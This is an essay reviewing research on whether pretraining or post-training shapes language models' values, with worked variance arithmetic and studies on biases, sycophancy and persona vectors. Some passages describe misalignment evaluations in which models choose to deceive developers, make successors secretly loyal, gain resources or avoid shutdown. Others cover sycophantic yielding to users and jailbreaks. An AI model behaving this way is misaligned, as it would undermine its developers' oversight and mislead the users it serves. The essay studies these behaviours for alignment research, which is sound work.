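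Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a base model with firm values would be harder to adapt to different products. They also expect that existing language models would have to act as teachers and rewrite the text. These teachers would get their values from ordinary post-training, so the plan depends on post-training working well enough, at least while nobody is trying to subvert the teacher. Drechsler and Plump add that values absorbed this way are hard to inspect. They would therefore add an explicit ranking of values, for example one that puts protecting life above telling the truth, so that a program can check each proposed action against it.

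### A large effect that explains little variance

Even if pretraining did correspond to genes, the argument would have a gap. The shared-environment estimate (C) measures the effect of differences among ordinary homes, whereas the effect of post-training is the change from base model to assistant. Post-training is a strong treatment that practically every commercial assistant receives. A treatment that everyone receives can have a large effect without explaining any variance, as with children in Minnesota who all learn English.

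Suppose three base models score 10, 20 and 30 out of 100 on a test of honesty. Three companies have post-training recipes that raise any model's score by 58, 60 and 62 points, respectively. Applying each recipe to each base model gives nine assistants.

| Base model | Score before post-training | Recipe X (+58) | Recipe Y (+60) | Recipe Z (+62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Q | 20 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
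| R | 30 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

The assistants built on base models P, Q and R average 70, 80 and 90, so the base models contribute a variance of (10² + 0² + 10²) ÷ 3 = 66.7. The post-training recipes average 78, 80 and 82, so they contribute (2² + 0² + 2²) ÷ 3 = 2.7. Pretraining therefore accounts for 96% of the total variance of 69.3, and post-training for 4%.

Post-training raised every model's honesty score by about 60 points, more than seven times the standard deviation among the nine assistants. The least honest assistant scores 68, well above the most honest base model's 30. But a behavioral geneticist who saw only the assistants would conclude that post-training hardly matters, because two assistants with the same recipe and unrelated base models would have an expected correlation of 0.04, about the same as adoptive siblings.

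In general, if b is a base model's score and t is the number of points a recipe adds, the share of variance that goes with post-training is

Var(t) ÷ (Var(b) + Var(t))

The average of t does not appear in the formula. Adding 20 points to every recipe's effect would leave the share at 4%.

Even when the recipes stay the same, post-training's share also depends on which models the researcher includes. If the researcher adds the three base models to the nine assistants, as a fourth recipe that contributes nothing, the share rises from 4% to 91%. If the base models had scored 19, 20 and 21 because their developers used nearly the same text, the share among the nine assistants would be 80%.

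Someone who accepts this could still defend a narrower claim, that the choice among ordinary post-training recipes makes little difference to a model's character. The adoption studies support a similar claim about ordinary parents. But the narrower claim would not limit how much an unusual recipe could change a model's character, or show that post-training is superficial.

Comparing total effects would not settle the question in favor of post-training either. Pretraining's total effect is to turn random weights, which produce gibberish, into a model that can write. Post-training depends on that ability, so the two effects are hard to measure on one scale.

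### What would test the claim

A fair test varies one stage, holds the other fixed, and measures what remains. Minder and colleagues do this by varying pretraining. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, also alter the pretraining text and test models before and after post-training. The simple sum above assumes that a recipe works the same way on every model. Crossing several base models with several recipes, as in the table, would also test that assumption.

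The base models need testing too, because the average effect of post-training can only be measured by comparison with them. Repeating some of the training runs with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The interventions in pretraining and post-training should also be similar in size. If a researcher adds a billion tokens about honesty to pretraining and a few thousand examples to post-training, pretraining may have a stronger effect only because it included more data about honesty.

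"Remaining" also needs a definition, since weights do not change with time alone. Researchers could test models in situations unlike any in their post-training, or train them further on something unrelated, such as programming, and then test them again. If pretraining has a more lasting effect than post-training, P, Q and R should each drift back toward their own earlier scores of 10, 20 and 30. If all three just become less predictable, or settle at some new score, the further training has changed them without restoring their earlier tendencies.

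## Experiments that cross pretraining with post-training

The closest counterpart to studying adoptive siblings and twins raised apart is to train each of several base models on each of several post-training datasets. If pretraining works like genes, two assistants that share a base model should be much more alike than two that share only post-training data.

### Swapping instruction data between base models

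Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a small version of this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI (about 7 billion weights) and Google's T5-11B (about 11 billion). They trained each model separately on two collections of instructions with example answers: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The original developers had used Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5, so Itzhak and colleagues call the swap cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some starting values, for a total of 12 models.

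They scored each model on 32 cognitive biases, errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. In a test of anchoring, the model plays a manager deciding what share of some equipment to use for a new testing method. One version of the question first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score measures how much this irrelevant number raises the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect. Most scores are averages over 1,000 such cases.

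The clearest result is for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. The direction of the bias depended on the base model, and the choice of fine-tuning data made almost no difference. Both base models had scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out.

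To compare all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a list and measured the distance between lists (the square root of the summed squared differences). They then grouped the models, either by base model or by instruction data, and asked how well each grouping fit. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette score is

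(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means that the model is much closer to its own group than to the other, and 0 means that it is no closer. The table gives the averages. In the middle column, each model's list has a separate score for each of 6,000 scenarios. The last column covers six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, two more base models, using Tulu-2 or another collection, ShareGPT.

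| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model fits best every time, but all the scores are low. A silhouette of 0.104 means that models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. The Llama 2 and Mistral result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Grouping by base model would therefore fit best by chance one time in ten.

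The variance in the 12 models' published scores can also be divided directly, as in a twin study. Because scores vary between seeds, even a label with no effect would appear to explain about 7% of the variance. The last column shows the results after subtracting this amount.

| Source of the differences | Share of variance, all 32 biases | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 13% |
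| Instruction data | 13% | 6% |
| Particular combination of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Random seed | 56% | 76% |

The base model mattered about twice as much as the instruction data, but the seed mattered far more than either. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, which is fair as a comparison with instruction data, but most of the differences among their models came from neither pretraining nor instruction data.

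Their training method may also have exaggerated the effect of pretraining. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10 on belief bias, whereas the original, fully fine-tuned version scored 0.50. On the framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer, their OLMo models averaged about 0.5 and their T5 models about 0.1, but the fully fine-tuned originals scored in the opposite order, with 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5. The gap between their models may therefore not reflect a lasting difference between the base models.

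OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Llama 2 and Mistral are closer to each other in design, and their developers used full fine-tuning, so the replication helps address both objections, though it covers only six models.

### Which questions a model gives way on

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is usually only the first step of post-training. In preference training, the model then learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as math problems, where a program can check the answer. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed models through all of these steps. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lineages,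 including 504 checkpoints from pretraining. Each lineage runs from a base model or earlier to a released model.

Sycophancy here means giving way to a user who offers no new evidence. In one test, the model reads an account by someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Huang and Cai supply the model's first verdict, for example that this was wrong. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the verdict without offering another, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Every checkpoint starts from the same first verdict, so Huang and Cai could compare checkpoints that would otherwise have answered differently. They used 240 moral accounts and, for some checkpoints, 240 factual claims as well.

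They measured yielding as the probability that a model drops its first verdict after the user disagrees, minus the probability that it does so after the user makes a neutral remark. In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training, although people often blame preference training for sycophancy. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps during midtraining, just after the developers introduced data containing instructions. Apertus v1 8B, an open Swiss model, is an exception. It yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised yielding from 0.10 to 0.27. Between base model and release, yielding changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

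A tendency that exists before post-training can change during it. On the factual claims, the amount of yielding before post-training was 0.06 for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.20 for the 70-billion-weight version. Three organizations then post-trained both sizes, and in two of the three cases the smaller model yielded more than the larger one afterward.

Huang and Cai also asked which questions a released model yields on, and whether earlier checkpoints yield on the same ones. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge even with a neutral remark, so they first predicted the released model's yielding on each question from how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. They then added how much the earlier checkpoint yielded under pressure and measured how far the prediction improved on questions they had held back:

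share of remaining error removed = 1 − (error with both) ÷ (error without the yielding data)

The table gives this share for moral accounts on which the user states the opposite opinion. A sibling is a model with the same base but different post-training.

| Released model | Its base model | After its own fine-tuning | After its own preference training | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% |
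| Tülu-3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 4% | 41% | 93% | 17% |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 14% | 90% | 94% | 21% |

Tülu-3 8B is the Allen Institute's version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its own checkpoint after preference training removes 85% of the remaining error, while its best sibling, Meta's version, removes only 19%. This contrast is a little exaggerated, because the preference-trained checkpoint is nearly the released model. In a fairer comparison, the base model removes 3% of the error and the fine-tuned checkpoint removes 44%, so most of the pattern must have formed during post-training.

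The OLMo-3 siblings have even more in common, since the developers started each Instruct model from a fine-tuned checkpoint of the matching Think model, but they still predict each other poorly. Hermes-3 8B and Meta's model, which were built on the same base, also differed greatly on the peanut story. When the user disagreed instead of making a neutral remark, the chance that the model would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 8B and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

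These siblings don't yield on much the same questions. That is strong evidence against comparing pretraining to genes for this behavior, because the comparison would make them identical twins raised apart, who should yield similarly. But the measure leaves out anything that a checkpoint's answers without pressure already predict. For some pretraining checkpoints, those answers alone explained 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's yielding. Part of that may be inherited, though some of the same stories are also difficult for unrelated models.

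The base model may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. When Huang and Cai added the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to the prediction for Tülu-3, the error fell by a further 18% of the original amount. The same procedure with unrelated models reduced the error by up to about 9%. The base model may therefore contain information specific to models trained from it, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

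Nobody in this study repeated a developer's post-training with a new random seed, so some of the difference between siblings could be due to chance. The developers also changed data, methods and amount of training together, so the results can't show which mattered.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning alone

Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping supervised fine-tuning and preference training. How much the base model yielded to pressure predicted the yielding of these versions much better than that of the ordinary Instruct and Think models. With all kinds of pressure combined, it removed 94% of the remaining error for the version trained on math, 91% for code, 81% for general tasks, 58% for a mixture, and 33% for following instructions, compared with 9% for Instruct and 4% for Think.

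The evidence for this exception is stronger for some versions than for others. When Huang and Cai asked the same questions in the models' chat format instead of with plain speaker labels, the figures fell to 76% for math, 58% for code, and between 5% and 20% for the other three. Training on math and code evidently leaves most of the base model's pattern in place, but it is unclear whether training on broader tasks does too.

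One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers someone else wrote. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found something similar for math ability. He compared 18 post-trained versions of two small models, most of them trained by different groups with reinforcement learning, on problems the starting models rarely solved. Groups that started from the same model tended to improve it on the same problems. Single runs from the same model agreed only moderately, with median correlations of 0.50 for one starting model and 0.33 for the other. The average improvement over several independent runs was highly repeatable, but these averages correlated at only 0.25 between the two starting models.

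The two starting models share their pretraining, because DeepSeek made one by fine-tuning the other on a larger model's written solutions. Pretraining therefore doesn't explain the difference between them. Duan also let one write answers ten times as long as the other, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result fits the one for sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning can change which problems a model is ready to learn, and reinforcement learning builds on the model it starts from.

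### How both results can hold

The cross-tuning results favor pretraining and the sycophancy results favor post-training, but they do not contradict each other, because the studies measured different behaviors, at different levels of detail, after different post-training.

Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan is designed to teach a model about anchoring or framing, so differences between base models have a good chance of surviving. Preference training, by contrast, rewards some ways of responding to a user who disagrees over others, and such responses are a central part of an assistant's job. Ability also seems to depend on the base model, and fine-tuning on a modest dataset can improve it only to a limited extent. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that when researchers trained three base models on many datasets, the strongest base model usually remained the strongest.

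Opinions follow the fine-tuning data more closely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two datasets and asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, made the models more neutral. For the smallest Llama, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15 and did not make the model more neutral.

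Standard preference training then changed the models' opinions much less, because the better and worse answers in its data usually took the same side. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference training did change the opinions. Preference training can therefore barely change a model's views on immigration but greatly change how it treats a user who disagrees, depending on how the better answers differ from the worse ones. These opinions are also more like political allegiances, which upbringing influences most in people, than like temperament. But the explanation may simply be that the datasets contain opinions for the model to copy.

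The level of detail matters because a model's average can stay the same while the questions that produce it change. Itzhak and colleagues mostly averaged each bias over 200 scenarios. When they kept the scenarios separate, the base model's advantage over the instruction data shrank from nearly four to one to about two to one. Huang and Cai likewise found that how much a model yields often predates post-training, but which questions it yields on does not. Studying a base model may therefore reveal a little about how sycophantic a new assistant built from it will be, but will reveal very little about which questions it will yield on.

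The post-training was also much heavier in the sycophancy study. Developers of released models adjust all the weights and usually add preference training, while the cross-tuned OLMo and T5 models had only light fine-tuning. Results from the models trained on math or code alone suggest that narrow post-training leaves the base model's habits in place even when it changes all the weights. Testing one set of crossed models for both cognitive biases and sycophancy, after light and full post-training, would show which of these differences matters most.

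### Random seeds and chance in development

Models with the same base and the same data that differ only in their random seed are like identical twins raised together. The seed corresponds to only one part of the non-shared environment (E), chance in development, because it changes the order of the data and some of the starting values but not the data itself.

The seed can still have a large effect. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. On a test of general knowledge, the same three scored 45%, 46% and 45%. Across the 32 biases, seeds accounted for about three-quarters of the variance, compared with 52% for E in human personality. Measurement error probably explains little of the seeds' share, because most scores are averages over many cases. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable,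 because a study with more varied base models or datasets would have given seeds a smaller share without changing their effect.

Chance matters during pretraining too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same safety training and compared which harmful requests they refused. Refusals correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one base model post-trained with different seeds. The correlation fell to 0.811 between base models pretrained with different seeds on the same kind of text, and to 0.779 when the text differed as well. Most of the disagreement between unrelated models therefore came from the random seed used in pretraining, and little came from the text. How often a model refused depended more on the text, which accounted for 49% of the variance.

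This complicates any claim that a trait comes from pretraining. Two assistants built on the same base model share the random effects of its pretraining run as well as its training text, so a trait they have in common might not appear again if a developer repeated the pretraining on the same text. In this respect, two pretraining runs on the same text are more like ordinary siblings, who inherit different random selections of their parents' genes, than like identical twins.

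The random seed used in pretraining may matter less for larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models with different seeds predict the next word during pretraining. The models' predictions became more alike early on, then diverged sharply, and later slowly became more alike again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. The models in the refusal study had at most a billion weights, far fewer than a commercial assistant, so its figures may overstate how much pretraining seeds matter in practice.

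Unlike parents, developers can also deal with chance differences by training several copies of a model with different random seeds, testing them all, and releasing only the one that behaves best.

### How much of the difference between models is stable

Before asking where a model's character comes from, researchers need to know that it has one. Models can give different answers when someone asks the same question twice, and some simply prefer high numbers on any scale. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these effects by having ten released models rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, funny or masculine a word is. The vocabulary included more than 100,000 words, and each model rated each word five times on a given scale, for about 75 million ratings in all. They treated each rating as a sum:

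rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is the pattern shared by all the models' ratings, such as one word being rated more exciting than another. The model term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word term is how one model's ratings of a particular word consistently differ from what the first two terms predict, and Kriegmair and Wulff count only this as individuality. Noise is the difference between repeated ratings of the same word by the same model.

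On average, agreement among the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, stable individuality for 16.9%, and general leanings and noise for the other 51%. Stable individuality therefore made up about a quarter of the variance that agreement didn't explain. Its share of the total variance ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is.

A model's quirks on different scales were also related. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's quirks on one scale from the other 13 scales, using first its own quirks and then other models' quirks. The model's own quirks explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance. This is good evidence that the differences are more than random variation in answers, although rating single words is very different from having a conversation. The five repetitions also used the same prompt, so the quirks might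 change with different wording.

All ten models had been post-trained, and they differed in architecture, pretraining and post-training, so the 16.9% could come from any of these. Giving the same words to a base model and several assistants built on it would show how much of this individuality they share.

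## Experiments that change pretraining and keep post-training the same

Researchers can isolate the effect of pretraining text by pretraining several models that are alike except for a small part of that text, then giving them all the same post-training. If pretraining text shapes a model as deeply as the argument from parenting suggests, the models should still differ after post-training.

### Documents about good and bad AI

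*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment of this kind. Tice and colleagues were worried about the many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict such text may learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when told that it is an AI.

The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, the last part of pretraining, which uses selected higher-quality text. The ordinary model got this text unchanged. For the filtered model, they replaced most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, with other documents. For the "good-AI" model, they added machine-written articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does what its developers would want. These made up about 1% of the training text. The "bad-AI"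 model got a similar amount of text in which the AI makes the opposite choice.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned answer always offers something that would help an AI with almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The added documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

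All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column shows the results with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Base model, textbook questions | Base model, article questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, with system prompt |
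|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 22% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad-AI | 40% | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good-AI | 6% | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Before post-training, the good-AI model chose the misaligned answer 36 percentage points less often than the ordinary model on the article questions. After post-training, the gap was 22 points without a system prompt and 24 with the system prompt used in the table. It was 29 points when the system prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the wording closest to that used for the base models. Between about 60% and 80% of the difference therefore remained. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per model, at about $35,000 each, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

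However, the post-training did little to change these choices. Its safety examples were mostly about users who ask for something dangerous or toxic, rather than AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Three released models of similar size, Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, chose the misaligned answer 19%, 8% and 13% of the time with the same system prompt. Their pretraining was different too, so post-training may not explain all of the improvement, but other training recipes can evidently produce rates well below the ordinary model's 34%.

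The good-AI documents also closely resembled the test. The effect was much weaker when Tice and colleagues instead used fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The good-AI model may therefore have learned how an AI should act in a certain kind of dilemma, rather than acquired a better character in general.

The personality results support the same conclusion. The four base models barely differed on the Big Five. The good-AI model scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits. Other kinds of text can change a model's Big Five scores. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as legal or literary writing, and the resulting models had different personality profiles. The researchers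 did no post-training afterward, so we don't know whether those profiles would have lasted.

### Why the bad-AI model improved

After post-training, the bad-AI model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model (21% compared with 34%), although it had made more before. With the system prompt, the same post-training lowered the rate by 30 percentage points in the bad-AI model, 11 in the ordinary model, 3 in the filtered model and none in the good-AI model. So the effects of pretraining and post-training don't add up here, unlike in the earlier example with three base models and three recipes. A developer who had tested only the base models would have wrongly expected the bad-AI model to make the most misaligned choices after post-training.

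Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of bad behavior represents it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the result depended on when the model saw the examples. The finished models chose the misaligned answer 42% of the time when the bad-AI documents appeared only in midtraining, and 43% when they appeared only in the last 1% of training, both more often than the ordinary model.

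These late versions were trained on only about a tenth as many bad-AI tokens, so a model may need many examples before the effect reverses. But the original bad-AI model had also begun to improve before post-training, early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad-AI documents. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and without repeated runs they can't rule out chance.

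### Values from the first token

Minder and colleagues tested whether it matters when a model first encounters the values its developers want it to have. They wrote a constitution setting out those values and had another language model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of it. Each comment was a first-person reflection of about 53 tokens, inserted at a random point. About half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections all express the same values, so they teach the model a consistent persona alongside the many other people whose writing it learns to predict.

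The main models had 3 billion weights. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another on the same reflections only in midtraining, and a third on them at both stages. Two others were never trained on them. All five then went through the same post-training, on conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the persona's values.

In one of the moral dilemmas, an AI discovers that the results of a life-saving drug trial are fabricated, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. Across these dilemmas, the model trained on the reflections from the first token made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model and 18 points less often than the ordinary model, so adding the reflections in midtraining had not helped. On the harder questions about the constitution, the first-token model scored 14 points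 higher than the midtraining model.

The first-token model's choices also differed, putting truthfulness and justice first, while those of the midtraining model and the models without reflections favored learning and creativity.

The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. The reflections made models more resistant no matter when in training they appeared, and the midtraining model resisted at least as well as the first-token model. When Minder and colleagues disabled the internal activity that produces refusals, every model became easy to jailbreak, but the first-token model kept its lead on the dilemmas and the constitution. Refusing harmful requests and choosing well in a dilemma therefore seem to depend on partly separate things, and only the second benefited from introducing the reflections early.

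### Why post-training had to match

The first-token model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues kept the same user prompts but replaced the persona's answers with the original answers from public datasets, the values the model had learned early no longer reduced its risky choices. Matching the post-training answers to the persona mattered much less for following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks.

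Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many speakers, and post-training has to establish which of them the assistant is. If the example answers sound like the reflections, the model can produce them by using the persona it already knows, which also brings in that persona's other values. If the answers sound like an ordinary chatbot, the model learns to draw on other speakers instead of that persona.

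Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested the models on prompts to which that article was relevant. The first-token model still cited the missing articles about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. The first-token model must have learned about the articles in pretraining and carried that knowledge over to its role as an assistant.

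Giving every model the same post-training can therefore favor some models over others. Here it favored the first-token model, and a different recipe given equally to all the models would have made the early values look much weaker. The share of safety examples in the recipe doesn't explain this advantage, because the first-token model kept its lead on the dilemmas when Minder and colleagues varied that share from zero to 60%.

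### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a more general version of this idea. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting what someone will write next requires some understanding of who is writing. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

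They point to several behaviors that would otherwise be odd. Asked why people crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude wrote about "our ancestors," as though it were human. When researchers started Claude's answer with words about a secret goal, Claude continued that the goal was to make paperclips, which is a common example in writing about dangerous AI but something post-training is unlikely to reward. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The good-AI documents may work the same way, by describing a character that the model later plays.

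Human characters can influence the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on stories about people, some of the characters' traits appeared in the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. This fits the idea that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for the Assistant as for people in stories.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with character traits. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B continue passages about a man called Alex, who was cruel in some versions and harmless in others. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the harmless versions from its average in the cruel ones. The result is a pattern of activity associated with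 cruelty, called a direction. Adding it while the model is writing makes the text crueler. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humor.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humor had barely developed by the end. Directions from early checkpoints could change the behavior of the finished, post-trained assistant. The earliest directions scored about 0.3 for similarity to those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Most results were similar in another model, Apertus 8B, but directions for cruelty from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

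Moskvoretskii and colleagues give good evidence that a model can represent traits such as cruelty, sycophancy and rudeness from very early on, but they don't show that pretraining determines how strongly the finished assistant will express them. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. But a personality score measures something very like that strength, since people all know what anger is and differ in how easily they become angry. In OLMo-3, preference training made the directions for cruelty and sycophancy less effective, and supervised fine-tuning did the same for rudeness.

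In the persona selection model, pretraining and post-training both play a large role, so the model doesn't support the claim that post-training is superficial. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains. The account is hard to refute because ordinary pretraining text includes nearly every kind of person, so almost any result of post-training could count as selecting one of them.

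For the same reason, Minder and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. They showed only that one modest round of post-training did not do so.

### Whether values need an early start

Tice and colleagues also varied the timing of the good-AI documents. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions.

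| When the documents appeared | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only (about the last 10%) | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Last 1% only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

With the system prompt, adding the documents only in midtraining gave about 80% of the benefit of adding them throughout, with a tenth as much added text. Adding them in the last 1% gave practically all of the benefit. Developers can therefore try different documents on an existing base model without pretraining it again. These results seem to contradict Minder and colleagues' finding that values introduced in midtraining had no effect on answers to the moral dilemmas.

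These results conflict less than they seem to. Late documents had the largest effect on the base models, but post-training undid more of it. Without a system prompt, post-training raised the rate from 6% to 24% in the midtraining model, but only from 9% to 13% in the model that had seen the documents throughout. So even in these results, starting early may have made the effect more durable, though with one run of each model the difference could be chance.

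The two tests also measure different things. The good-AI documents described AI systems in situations like those in the questions, including the textbook questions, so a model could benefit from having seen such documents recently. Minder's reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, and a model had to apply the values in them to dilemmas that no reflection had mentioned. Minder and colleagues also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which is closer to a specific habit, and for that they too found that midtraining was enough.

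Size doesn't easily explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a fifth as much text. There, the first-token model led the midtraining model by only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the harder constitution questions. The benefit of an early start therefore seems to grow with model size and the amount of training text. But Tice's models were more than twice as large as Minder's largest, and they still benefited a good deal from late documents. Training the same models on both the good-AI documents and the reflections, early in some and late in others, would show whether the kind of text or the kind of test matters more.

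A third study suggests that there may be no single best time to introduce safety material. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until a chosen point, then added examples of refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain the danger. Models that first saw this material 20% or 60% of the way through were often the safest when they generated text in the usual way. Introducing it from the beginning worked best when text was generated with a search that drops any continuation the model itself is likely to label as harmful. Models that started later also saw less of the material overall, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

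### Larger models and heavier post-training

Minder's models had at most 3 billion weights and Tice's had 6.9 billion, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, and Tice's also used preference training, but neither used reinforcement learning. The effects of changing pretraining might therefore not survive a commercial developer's post-training.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) showed that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if their midtraining documents describe different principles. This suggests that midtraining can affect what a model learns from later examples.

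Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found how easily later examples can override midtraining. Their models, the largest with about 110 billion weights, assign crews to trading voyages. One version learned in midtraining that dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and another learned that they choose the cheapest crews. Both then learned from 8,192 examples in which either policy would lead to the same crew. When the policies would later lead to different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

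The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor the opposite policy. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But in conversation, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This helps explain why the good-AI documents had such a lasting effect. Midtraining determined the outcome when the later examples were ambiguous, and Tice's post-training examples rarely dealt with deception or power-seeking. A few examples that did might have changed the result a lot. But Baines and colleagues did not add their documents earlier in pretraining, so values learned from the start might be harder to override.

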